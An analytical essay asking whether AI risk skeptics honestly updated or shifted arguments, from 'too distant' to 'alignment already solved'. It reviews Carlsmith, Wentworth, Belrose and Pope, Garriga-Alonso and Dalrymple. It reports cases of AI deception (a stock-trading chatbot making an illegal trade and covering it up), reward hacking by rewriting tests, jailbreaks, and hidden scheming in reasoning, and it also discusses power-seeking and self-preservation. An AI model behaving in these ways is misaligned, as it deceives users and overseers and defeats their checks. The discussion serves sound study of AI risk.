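# Rational update or goalpost moving: how AI risk skeptics' arguments changed from "too distant" to "already solved"

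## The two arguments and the conclusion they share

AI risk skeptics, who include prominent AI researchers, think the danger of humans losing control of advanced artificial intelligence does not call for special precautions now. Around 2015, many argued that AI powerful enough to be dangerous was too far off to worry about. By the mid-2020s, a common argument was that developers could already get AI systems to do what people want. Some observers think the skeptics learned from how AI came to be built. Others think they moved the goalposts, replacing a failed argument with a new one so they could keep the same conclusion.

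Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google and Baidu, has made both arguments. In a 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told the US Senate in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that advanced AI systems are "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey laws and not cause harm.

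### The case for concern as a chain

The case for special precautions needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them fails:

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon enough to matter (timing).
2. That AI may not pursue what its developers or users intend (misalignment).
3. The resulting failure would be grave, perhaps permanent (severity).
4. Work done now would reduce the danger (usefulness).

The best-known detailed version, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises about the period to 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power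 on a damaging scale; (5) this will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise given the ones before it, then multiplied them to get about 5 percent. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

A skeptic can concentrate on one link because the probabilities of the links are multiplied, so lowering one lowers the product. In his Senate statement, for example, Ng put the chance that a leading AI system "goes rogue" in the next hundred years at less than 0.1 percent, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice or stop it at less than 1 percent, and the chance that it then gains the ability to wipe out humanity at less than 1 percent. Multiplying these figures gives one in ten million. His remark about what AI systems already know comes under the 0.1 percent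 figure, as a reason for thinking misalignment unlikely. Replacing that figure with 10 percent raises the product to one in a hundred thousand. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. In 2015 he had said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, but none of his three factors is the chance that powerful AI arrives within the century.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, sets out an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an "alignment survival story" in which AI becomes extremely powerful and people succeed in giving it human values. The already-solved argument is a confident version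 of that story, while the too-distant argument is that AI will not become extremely powerful for a long time. A person can consistently believe both, and either belief would support the conclusion that no special precautions are needed now.

The too-distant argument supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because a distant danger is still a danger. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the two-premise argument covers the next few thousand years, so a delay of several centuries would not refute it. To get from "far off" to "do nothing yet", a skeptic must also deny that early work is useful. Ng did so in 2015, when he said that work on the problem was "just not productive" at that point. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of skeptical arguments by a computer scientist who rejects most of them, gives the standard reply that safety methods may take even longer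 to develop than the AI does, in which case the spare time is a reason to start. The too-distant argument also weakens as powerful AI comes nearer, and anyone who relies on it alone must then either accept precautions or find another reason to refuse them.

The too-distant argument, if true, also weakens the already-solved argument. Ng said in 2015 that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If that is right, the good behavior of today's systems is little evidence about how dangerous ones will behave, because engineers will build those differently. Carlsmith makes the general point that timelines affect how much present-day systems can teach us about future risks. The already-solved argument is therefore strongest when powerful AI is close and resembles current systems, which is when the too-distant argument is weakest. It would at least be coherent for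 a skeptic to move from the too-distant argument to the already-solved one as AI advanced.

### What developers mean by alignment, and how they attempt it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The usual example of failure is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the story to show the gap between a stated objective and what a person actually wants. Alignment can also fail when the objective is stated well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, lists the possibility that a system develops goals that match the intended ones throughout training but diverge from them after release. Alignment therefore requires a system both to understand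 what people want and to act on it, including in situations its developers never tried.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers have the model predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce its errors. To predict court reports, advice columns and novels well, the model has to capture a good deal about what people permit and condemn, even though nobody writes in a rule that theft is wrong. This is the most natural support for Ng's phrase "smart enough to know". The same text also contains fraud, threats and propaganda, and the model learns to predict those as well.

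Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is further training that rewards answers people prefer. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its scores to push the language model toward answers that people would probably like. RLHF is a large part of why a chatbot answers a question politely instead of continuing the text, and why it turns down some requests. RLHF directly rewards approval, and people can approve of a wrong answer when they cannot see the error.

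Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the objective was meant to capture. For example, if developers reward a coding system whenever a program passes its tests, the system can earn the reward by fixing the program or by rewriting the tests so that a broken program passes. Skeptics can regard rewriting the tests as an ordinary bug, the kind engineers fix every day. People worried about AI regard it as a small example of the failure they fear, and they expect such failures to become harder to catch as systems become more capable than the people checking them.

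### Three versions of the already-solved argument

"Alignment is not a problem" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally easy to refute.

The boldest version is that developers have already solved it. Ng's Senate statement comes close to this. Besides the remark about what AI systems know, he cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that current AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harm, as opposed to harm that a skilled adversary intends. Because this version is about existing systems, anyone who can test them can check it. It is also the version most vulnerable to counterevidence, since one well-documented case of a leading model working against its developers' intentions counts directly against it.

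A more cautious skeptic says that ordinary engineering will eventually solve alignment. Yampolskiy's survey quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Facebook, on the imagined robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a coffee. LeCun wrote that people would have to be brilliant engineers to build it, yet careless enough to leave out "any obvious safeguards". The survey also reports the blogger Alexander Kruel's argument that each generation of AI must be better than its rivals at understanding and doing what humans mean, or it will not survive research and market competition. Yampolskiy replies that a product can be better than its rivals without being perfect or even great, as the poor quality of almost all existing software shows. Failures in today's models do little to weaken the engineering argument, since engineers expect faults and plan to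 fix them. Evidence that the faults persist despite serious effort, or grow with capability, would weaken it much more.

Other skeptics hold that there was never a real problem to solve. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said of a superintelligent system in April 2024: "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". In the post with the coffee robot, LeCun also argued that evolution built the drive for resources and influence into humans, and that nobody has a reason to build it into machines. This dispute is about theory. The opposing claim, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off. Cappelen and colleagues, who think alignment quite likely to fail, concede that the exact strength of this argument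 is still under investigation.

LeCun's post shows that one person can hold two of these positions at once. That is legitimate, but it makes it hard to identify which argument the person is relying on. If a skeptic defends "solved today" until a model misbehaves, then "engineers will fix it" until they fail to, and then "it was never dangerous anyway", the skeptic has again changed arguments and kept the same conclusion. To judge whether someone has moved the goalposts, we need to know which position they held at the time.

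### A person's argument and a camp's argument

The claim that skeptics changed their argument can describe individuals or the whole camp. An individual changes arguments when they later give a different reason for the same conclusion. The camp's argument changes when a different reason becomes the usual one among people who share the conclusion, which can happen without any individual changing their argument.

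Imagine ten skeptics in 2015, seven of whom say that powerful AI is too distant to worry about and three of whom say that alignment will be easy. Over the next ten years AI advances quickly, and the seven become worried and stop being skeptics. Four newcomers join who think alignment is easy. The camp's usual argument has changed, but nobody has kept the same conclusion and found a new reason for it. The seven who left did so honestly, because their argument no longer held. An observer who read only the skeptics' articles from 2015 and 2025 would see the change and might well call it goalpost moving.

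How far the camp has changed is uncertain. Yampolskiy's 2021 list includes both "Too Far" and "So Easy it will be Solved Automatically", so both arguments predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The older argument also persisted afterward. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics were split almost evenly, while safety researchers mostly disagreed. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and this high bar may have made it seem more distant. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted responded, and a single survey cannot show a trend. Field also did not ask whether alignment is solved. The closest statement was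 that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 35 percent agreed with it.

Even Ng's change of argument is less clear than his two best lines suggest. In the 2015 interview he also said that he saw no path for "the software we write to turn evil", so he already doubted that AI would become misaligned, as well as thinking the risk was distant. He may have changed his argument, or he may have held both reasons all along and stressed whichever suited the moment.

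The same question applies to people who worry about AI. Adamczewski observed in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that members of that community have made several quite different arguments for prioritizing AI since the early ones, which centered on the alignment problem. Carlsmith sees some drift but says the basic argument has stayed the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower humans. Any rule that faults skeptics for changing their reasons should apply to their opponents too.

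The history matters because most people cannot check claims about alignment themselves and have to decide how far to trust the experts who make them. Listeners learn almost nothing from an expert who says "no special precautions" now but would have said it however AI had turned out. An expert's view deserves more weight if it has followed the evidence, including unwelcome evidence.

Whether the already-solved argument is true depends on how AI systems behave, and a person with poor reasons for believing it can still be right. Swoboda and colleagues deliberately set aside who makes the arguments they examine. That is the proper way to judge whether an argument is sound, but it leaves open whom to trust. Each side also questions the other's motives. Yampolskiy points out that many AI researchers' careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development. Ng told the Senate that non-profits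 have a financial incentive to "create phantoms" and then raise money to fight them. Both men could be right about these incentives, but the incentives don't affect how hard alignment is.

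## The case that skeptics updated on evidence

On a charitable reading, skeptics changed their argument because they learned more about the technology. In this account, nobody in 2015 knew how engineers would build powerful AI, so nobody could study how to make it safe, and it was reasonable to call such work premature. Over the next decade engineers settled on a method that happened to give machines a working knowledge of what people want. Skeptics who had wanted to wait until they knew what the technology would look like could then examine it and find it manageable, so the new evidence supported their original conclusion.

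This is more than a convenient story only if the change in method bears on alignment itself, not just on how capable AI became. The skeptics must also have expected good news in advance, because saying it was "too early to tell" is not a prediction of either good or bad news.

### Why human values looked hard to convey

The most impressive AI systems of the mid-2010s learned to play games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Somebody has to write the scoring rule, which is easy for Go because the rules of the game determine who won. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Nothing in that process involved people or what they care about. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, DeepMind's Seb Krier has noted that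 it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system human values, and in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether AI would ever understand those values.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a compact version of the worry from Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. If the state of the world depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, a system that optimizes the objective will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. For example, an AI might run a steelworks with a score that counts only tons of steel, where every thousand liters of river water it diverts adds one gram. Diverting water doesn't lower the score, so the best-scoring plan takes the whole river. Adding the river to the score protects it, but the same thing then happens to something else the score omits. More capable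 systems make this worse because they find plans further from anything the designer imagined.

A human manager would stop long before the river ran dry, because she already knows that people want a river. In the 2010s picture of AI, there was no obvious way to give a machine that background knowledge.

### What pretraining changed

A language model learns a great deal about human values in pretraining, before anyone gives it a task, whereas a game-playing agent learns its task first and needs human values added afterward. The language model's developers can therefore use the word "harmless" instead of defining it in code. Anthropic relies on this when it trains its Claude models on a written constitution, a document of principles that would be useless to a system that lacked the concepts in it. If a user asks such a model to raise steel output, it can recognize that draining the river is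 unacceptable even if the user didn't mention water.

An AI system could recognize human values without acting on them, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, estimated the probability of each before ChatGPT existed. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from a perfect simulation of every molecule in a person. The simulation contains that person's values, since it would predict everything she does, but nobody could find them in it. Real systems cannot include that much detail, so they have to summarize. Wentworth observed that neural networks trained only to predict had developed simple internal signals for concepts such as "tree", sometimes a single artificial neuron. He gave a 70 percent chance that such networks would come to represent human values in a similarly simple way.

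His second step was to get a system to aim at those values. A system trained on human feedback might learn to pursue either what people value or whatever earns a good rating. Wentworth hoped that a system with a ready-made concept of human values would use it as the easiest way to score well. The feedback would have to be accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the raters' particular mistakes, and he warned that there might be no level of noise that meets both conditions. He gave this step a 10 to 20 percent chance of working. Multiplying that by the odds of the first step gives 7 to 14 percent, which he rounded to about 10. He halved that for the long run because people would be trusting one AI to align its successors without any sure way to check it.

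Given these numbers, good results from pretraining alone justify only limited optimism. Even if today's language models fully confirmed the first step, raising Wentworth's 70 percent to 100, the total would rise only to between 10 and 20 percent, because most of his doubt was about the second step. Confidence also requires evidence that models act on what they have learned. Wentworth expected failures at this second step to be hard to see, since developers who keep whichever systems seem to work will also keep some with hidden failures.

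### Predictions made before the technology existed

The strongest support for the charitable reading is that skeptics who said "too early" often also predicted that safety would become tractable once engineers had something concrete to work on. Those who made that prediction in advance did not invent it to replace a failed argument.

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who expected AI safety to be solved more or less by default. Rohin Shah, one of the four, summarized the interviews in his *Alignment Newsletter*. All four were more optimistic about solving the problem later, when people would know more about it. Adam Gleave, then a young AI researcher, thought his colleagues were neglecting safety because it seemed premature, and that they would have many more techniques as powerful AI came closer. He gave about a 10 percent chance that the problem was as hard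 as the pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believed. The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries and said effort would be far more effective once there was a concrete design. Shah predicted that AI systems would increasingly use concepts that humans can understand, even when they were perhaps ten times as intelligent as people, which would make them easier to oversee. His forecast closely resembles what optimists now say pretraining achieved.

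The interviewees also said what their optimism depended on, so others can hold them to it. Shah gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. If progress came in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, though he was very uncertain about that figure. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he would change his mind if more powerful systems began to misbehave in telling ways, such as by behaving well until they had a chance to turn on their operators.

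The forecast does not justify "no special precautions", though. Christiano thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that concerted effort could halve the loss. Gleave thought that serious attempts to build general AI justified some safety work. Even Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people on the problem. They were predicting that people would notice problems and fix them, so a skeptic who goes straight from "too early to work on" to "no need to work on" leaves out work that the prediction assumes. Hanson's reason for waiting also no longer applies once there is a concrete design. If language models are that design, his argument implies that the postponed effort should be made now.

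Tobias Baumann came closer to that conclusion several years before ChatGPT. He estimated about a 90 percent chance that people would align advanced AI with its operators' goals, or about 80 percent after allowing for the views of others. He expected AI to arrive gradually enough for people to handle it with ordinary engineering, and expected alignment to receive heavy funding if it proved to be a serious problem. He took this as some support for working on other things, such as AI policy and getting people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings.

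An even earlier example is *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that made AI risk widely known. Davis disputed Bostrom's view that getting a machine to behave ethically is an especially difficult problem. Yann LeCun made a similar claim in early 2016, in the Facebook post that Muehlhauser was replying to. LeCun wrote that any risk was at least a few decades off and that a takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a very powerful car with no brakes. Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, pointed out that he and Bostrom also thought the danger was probably decades away, so LeCun's disagreement with them rested on the engineering claim.

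LeCun's better-known comparison, which Geo News reported in *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, likens worrying about AI safety now to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. The comparison contains both of the skeptics' arguments, that the machine does not exist yet and that people will make it safe when it does. He made it in 2023, however, so the 2016 post is better evidence of what he predicted in advance.

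The jet comparison holds only if AI failures stay small enough to learn from. TIME's 2023 article *Yann LeCun* included a version of it, and the editors added that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun accepts that kind of harm. In comments collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. After a plane crash, other engineers are still alive to study the wreckage, but people who fear losing control of AI expect at least one failure that would leave nobody to study it.

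Early statements like these show that Davis and LeCun did not invent the engineering argument after the distance argument failed. But they also complicate the charitable reading, because both men thought alignment manageable before language models gave anyone much reason to, so pretraining cannot have been what first convinced them. Pretraining doesn't seem to have mattered to LeCun's view later either. He told TIME that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines, and that AI safety is an engineering problem "we haven't even begun to solve". He proposed hard-wiring objectives into a different kind of system.

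### Belrose and Pope: training as a means of control

In late 2023, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control*, in which they argued that the way developers train AI makes it easy to control. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had recently won a $50,000 prize for an essay arguing against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its values diverge from ours.

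Belrose and Pope argue that developers have finer tools for shaping an AI than parents have for shaping a child. Parents can encourage kindness through example, praise and punishment, but they cannot adjust the connections in a child's brain. AI developers can do the equivalent, because training calculates which small change to each number inside a neural network would bring the output closer to the target, then makes all those changes together. Belrose and Pope call this "white box" access. They infer that, since parents' crude methods already produce mostly decent people, much finer ones should produce decent AI more reliably.

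Pope and Belrose also argue that a network should learn basic human values early, because they are simple and widely shared, and build them into its decisions. An AI would then be aligned well before it was capable of destroying civilization. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they still estimate a 1 percent risk of human extinction from AI, which they called "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes himself is much more pessimistic.

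Critics first objected to the phrase "white box". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* argues that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied under the *Quick takes* that this missed the point, because white-box training steers a system better than reward and punishment from outside, even if the trainer has no idea how the system works. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what the training steers toward, since training would reinforce a persuasive falsehood just as precisely if raters approved of it.

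How much this matters depends on how good the raters are compared with the system. One commenter on Byrnes's reply shared the optimism about systems not much smarter than people, but could not tell whether Belrose and Pope meant their argument to cover systems much smarter than the smartest humans. Raters would miss the falsehood most often with those much smarter systems.

The white-box argument also does little to explain why anyone would have changed their mind between 2015 and 2023. Engineers trained the networks in the first AlphaGo with the same kind of calculation, so a skeptic could have made this argument in 2015. Belrose has since insisted that it does not require future AI to resemble a language model. The argument therefore applies more widely, but it also doesn't need any evidence from language models. The claim that networks learn human values easily does more to explain a change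 of mind, because no machine could discuss a moral dilemma sensibly in 2015, and millions of people had used one that could by 2023.

### Garriga-Alonso: better behavior than the theory predicted

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, told Transformer that he quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His argument is more empirical than Belrose and Pope's. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he takes the classic theory to predict that heavier training on imperfect measures of success will give AI values that humans don't share. He observes that as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning, models have become smarter and better at following their developers' intent. He then goes through the apparent counterexamples.

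The first is deception. Researchers at Apollo, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, had a chatbot play a stock trader. One colleague gave the chatbot inside information about a merger and warned it about insider trading, and another said everyone was counting on it. The chatbot made the illegal trade and then covered it up. Garriga-Alonso thinks it reasonably guessed that its managers wanted the trade and wanted to be able to deny it. He cites a result in which the rate of misconduct was nearly 0 percent when instructions strongly discouraged it and nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it. In his view, the model had no hidden aim and had misread what people wanted.

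The result is good evidence that the model obeys emphatic instructions. It is less reassuring about what the model does without them, since the model made the trade despite the colleague's warning.

His next piece of evidence addresses an old objection. A commenter on Baumann's post had warned that if developers train a system against a learned measure of what people want, the system will exploit the measure's errors. With the methods of the time, the result was often worse than random behavior, judged by what people actually wanted. Garriga-Alonso cites a 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model according to what the detector found. The rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the model did not learn to fool the detector, even though they never updated it during training. The commenter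 had allowed that training against a learned measure would work when the measure was strong and the optimizer weak, so the experiment may show that this condition holds at present, but it cannot show that it will still hold as optimizers improve.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, give Garriga-Alonso's view less support. He thinks they confuse a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and he expected them to fade as models improved. But when researchers at FAR.AI tested this, larger models without explicit safety training were not consistently harder to trick, and attacks gained more from scale than defenses did. Larger models did learn more efficiently from training against attacks, which might eventually favor defenders. Garriga-Alonso calls the result "basically a wash".

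He says he has seen far less reward hacking than he would have expected from so much reinforcement learning, and that each new release seems to reduce it. Models also admit to it when asked and say it is wrong. He mentions an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told a model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, and it then misbehaved less in other ways. He takes this to mean that the other misbehavior had come from the model learning to see itself as bad.

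The objection he takes most seriously is that today's models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide any plans to do so. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he says nobody has seen them scheming in that reasoning to take over the world. This is a good argument about models that cannot conceal their thoughts, but it loses force as models improve, because the capability that would make a takeover possible would also help a model conceal its plans. He also acknowledges that training can teach a model to hide its scheming.

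Garriga-Alonso infers from this that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining, that a little further training pushes them firmly toward the good, and that developers can then use each aligned model to help align the next. Wentworth halved his estimate for this handover because nobody would have a sure test of whether the first model was aligned. Garriga-Alonso is "not fully convinced" of his own thesis. He wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things for alignment" and to watch for warning signs, and he still counts bioterrorism and concentrated power among the world's big problems. He did not have the evidence needed to tell whether the systems of late 2026 still fit his description.

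### Worried researchers who became less worried

Skeptics have an interest in concluding they were right, so revisions by people who used to be worried are better evidence. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, directs a program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that aims to make AI provably safe. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov found this strange because he thought Dalrymple understood the danger better than almost anyone and had produced one of the most complete plans for dealing with it.

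Dalrymple's reasons closely match the charitable reading. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says that AlphaZero had convinced him that a machine could be a brilliant strategist without any moral understanding. He now thinks the most efficient way to build a capable system involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says it is crucial that today's systems absorb human literature before they begin to optimize for goals. He still regards AlphaZero as proof that people could build an amoral optimizer by training one from scratch.

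For most of the past decade, he had no dismissal of AI risk to defend. But he told Vals that about 14 years ago he had written that he was "just not worried about AI risk". He gave up that view after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, later officially retracted the comments, and is now tempted to withdraw the retraction. This history partly supports the charitable reading, because he became worried when the evidence looked bad and relaxed when it looked good. But he has also returned to a belief he once held and liked, and people can be too quick to accept evidence that they were right the first time.

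Dalrymple's estimate fell from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, a roughly twelvefold drop in the odds (from between 2:3 and 1:1 to between 1:19 and 2:23). To justify that change, what he observed must be about twelve times as likely in a world where AI spares humanity as in one where it doesn't. Much of what he observed came from long conversations with language models. Gabriel Alfour, his partner in the *Dialogue*, objects that people who talk to models at length tend to get their own ideas back, and that the models' failures become harder to notice as the models get better at giving people what they expect. Dalrymple acknowledges that his 2024 position should make him suspicious of his new one.

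He also agrees with Alfour that language models often deceive their users. He puts much of the blame on the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach programming, which he says rewarded cheating. This concession matters because reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, is the method that worried people in the 2010s. Developers now apply it on top of pretraining, so anyone who feared it but found pretraining reassuring has to ask how much of each goes into a given model.

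Dalrymple's testimony supports the "already solved" argument less directly than one would think from his numbers. He does not want humans to keep control of the distant future, and he hopes AI will eventually revise the values its creators gave it. He is optimistic that AI will turn out to be good, but a system could be good by his standards and still refuse to do what its developers or users intend.

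Other researchers have become more hopeful because AI has improved gradually. In the 2010s many feared that people would have to align the first dangerous system on the first try. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models, and Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail many times and recover because no single new model gains a decisive advantage. Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on this condition. Yet Leike says the work so far has been "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining, but he has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Dalrymple calls the 5–8 percent risk he estimates unacceptable. These people have seen the same good news the skeptics cite and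 still ask for precautions.

Their testimony shows that the evidence could move an honest and well-informed person toward optimism, but not that it moved the skeptics. Of the two best-known skeptics, LeCun rejects the premise that language models lead to human-level AI. The explanation fits Andrew Ng better, because he told the Senate that AI systems already have the kind of knowledge that pretraining supplies. But his illustrative figures put the risk at one in ten million. Belrose and Pope, who argued for optimism at length, put the risk of extinction at one in a hundred, a hundred thousand times higher. Even if pretraining reassured Ng, it does not explain why he was so much more reassured than they were.

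## The case that the conclusion came first

On the uncharitable reading, some skeptics had already decided that AI needed no special precautions, and they used whichever argument best supported that decision at the time. They said the risk was too distant until AI began to advance quickly, and then they said the problem was already solved. This reading doesn't require anyone to have lied. In motivated reasoning, which researchers have studied in experiments, people weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, and they can sincerely believe they are being fair.

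A new argument for an old conclusion is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because honest people find new arguments too. Critics of the skeptics need to point to something an honest person would have been unlikely to do.

### The skipped stage

When people say it is too early to do a job, they imply that there will be a right time to do it. An inspector might say it is too early to inspect a bridge because nobody has built it. Once cars are crossing it, he might say there is no need to inspect it because it is obviously holding up. Both remarks sound reasonable, and the bridge may be safe, but together they suggest that he never meant to inspect it.

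The same argument about an AI risk skeptic goes as follows:

1. Around 2015, the skeptic said it was too early to work on keeping advanced AI under control.
2. If timing was the real objection, the work would become due at some point, roughly when engineers knew how they would build powerful AI but had not yet built it.
3. The skeptic later said the work was unnecessary, because AI systems already do what people want or soon will.
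4. At no point in between did the skeptic say that the time had come.
5. So timing was probably not the skeptic's real objection.

This inference is only probable, since a busy person can miss the right moment. But a skeptic whose only objection was timing should have been at least briefly worried when language models began to improve quickly, or should have explained why the moment had passed. A skeptic who had already decided against worrying had no reason to ask whether the time had come. This would be easy to check if skeptics had named the right moment in advance, as Robin Hanson did when he said safety work should wait for a concrete design.

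The second premise is the easiest to dispute. "Too early" can mean too early to do the necessary work, or too early to tell whether any work is necessary. A skeptic who meant the latter could look at the first capable systems, find them well behaved, and move directly from "too early" to "unnecessary". But finding that out requires testing how the systems behave in situations their developers never tried, so even this skeptic should at some point have asked for those tests.

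Andrew Ng is a weaker example of the skipped stage than his two best-known remarks suggest. In his 2023 Senate statement, he asked Congress to give agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology more money to develop realistic scenarios for AI catastrophes and estimate the probability of each. He also wanted the largest AI platforms to open themselves to outside scrutiny. However, he had already called the risk of an AI takeover "vanishingly small", and he was asking the agencies to measure the risk, not to research how to control AI.

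The argument does not apply to Yann LeCun's 2023 remarks. He said that engineers had not begun to solve AI safety, so his position was still "too early". His comparison with the turbojet also includes the missing stage, because engineers spent decades making jets reliable.

Other skeptics combine a timing argument with a safety argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists Ng cited, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes six of its claims, including that people shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough, and that they can keep AI safe by controlling it even if they fail to align it. If that summary is fair, Narayanan and Kapoor never dropped the timing argument. Their safety argument also differs from the claim that the problem is already solved, since it would hold even for a system with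 the wrong goals. The skipped-stage argument works only against someone who switched from "too early" to "unnecessary".

### The reply that other people did the work

The skeptics' best reply is that the missing stage did happen, but other people did the work. Suppose a homeowner says it is too early to fix her roof, goes abroad for a few years, and comes back to find that her neighbor has fixed it. She can honestly go from saying "too early" to saying "unnecessary" without ever having said "now". On this account, researchers worked out how to align AI between 2015 and 2023, and the skeptics only had to notice that the methods worked.

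RLHF, the training that rewards answers people prefer, is the best example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach AI systems tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which clip was better. As with chatbots, a separate network learned to predict those choices and supplied the scores for training. If *R*(A) is the total score that this network gives clip A, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

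*e*^*R*(A) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A scores two points more than B, its chance rises to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. The researchers used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how anyone would write a scoring rule for that.

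The researchers did this with AI risk in mind. In their introduction, they linked the difficulty of writing scoring rules to worries about misalignment, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. They wrote that successfully communicating people's objectives to AI systems would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns".

This history gives the critics a strong rejoinder. If RLHF is one of the reasons skeptics can now relax, then the advice not to work on the problem was wrong. Ng said in 2015 that such work was "just not productive", and the RLHF paper came out two years later. If Christiano and his colleagues had taken that advice, they would not have done the work that skeptics now rely on. A model that behaves well because its developers trained it to is evidence that precautions work, and it gives little reason to stop taking them.

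RLHF came only partly from safety research, though. Christiano and colleagues credited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and said their method followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. They also cited a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal by watching them. Ng had therefore helped to start research on teaching machines what people want, fifteen years before he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He could reasonably say that he had always supported this kind of engineering and objected only to speculation about machines turning evil. If so, he disagreed with researchers like Christiano less than he seemed to, because they were doing that engineering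 partly to prevent the outcome he thought too remote to work on.

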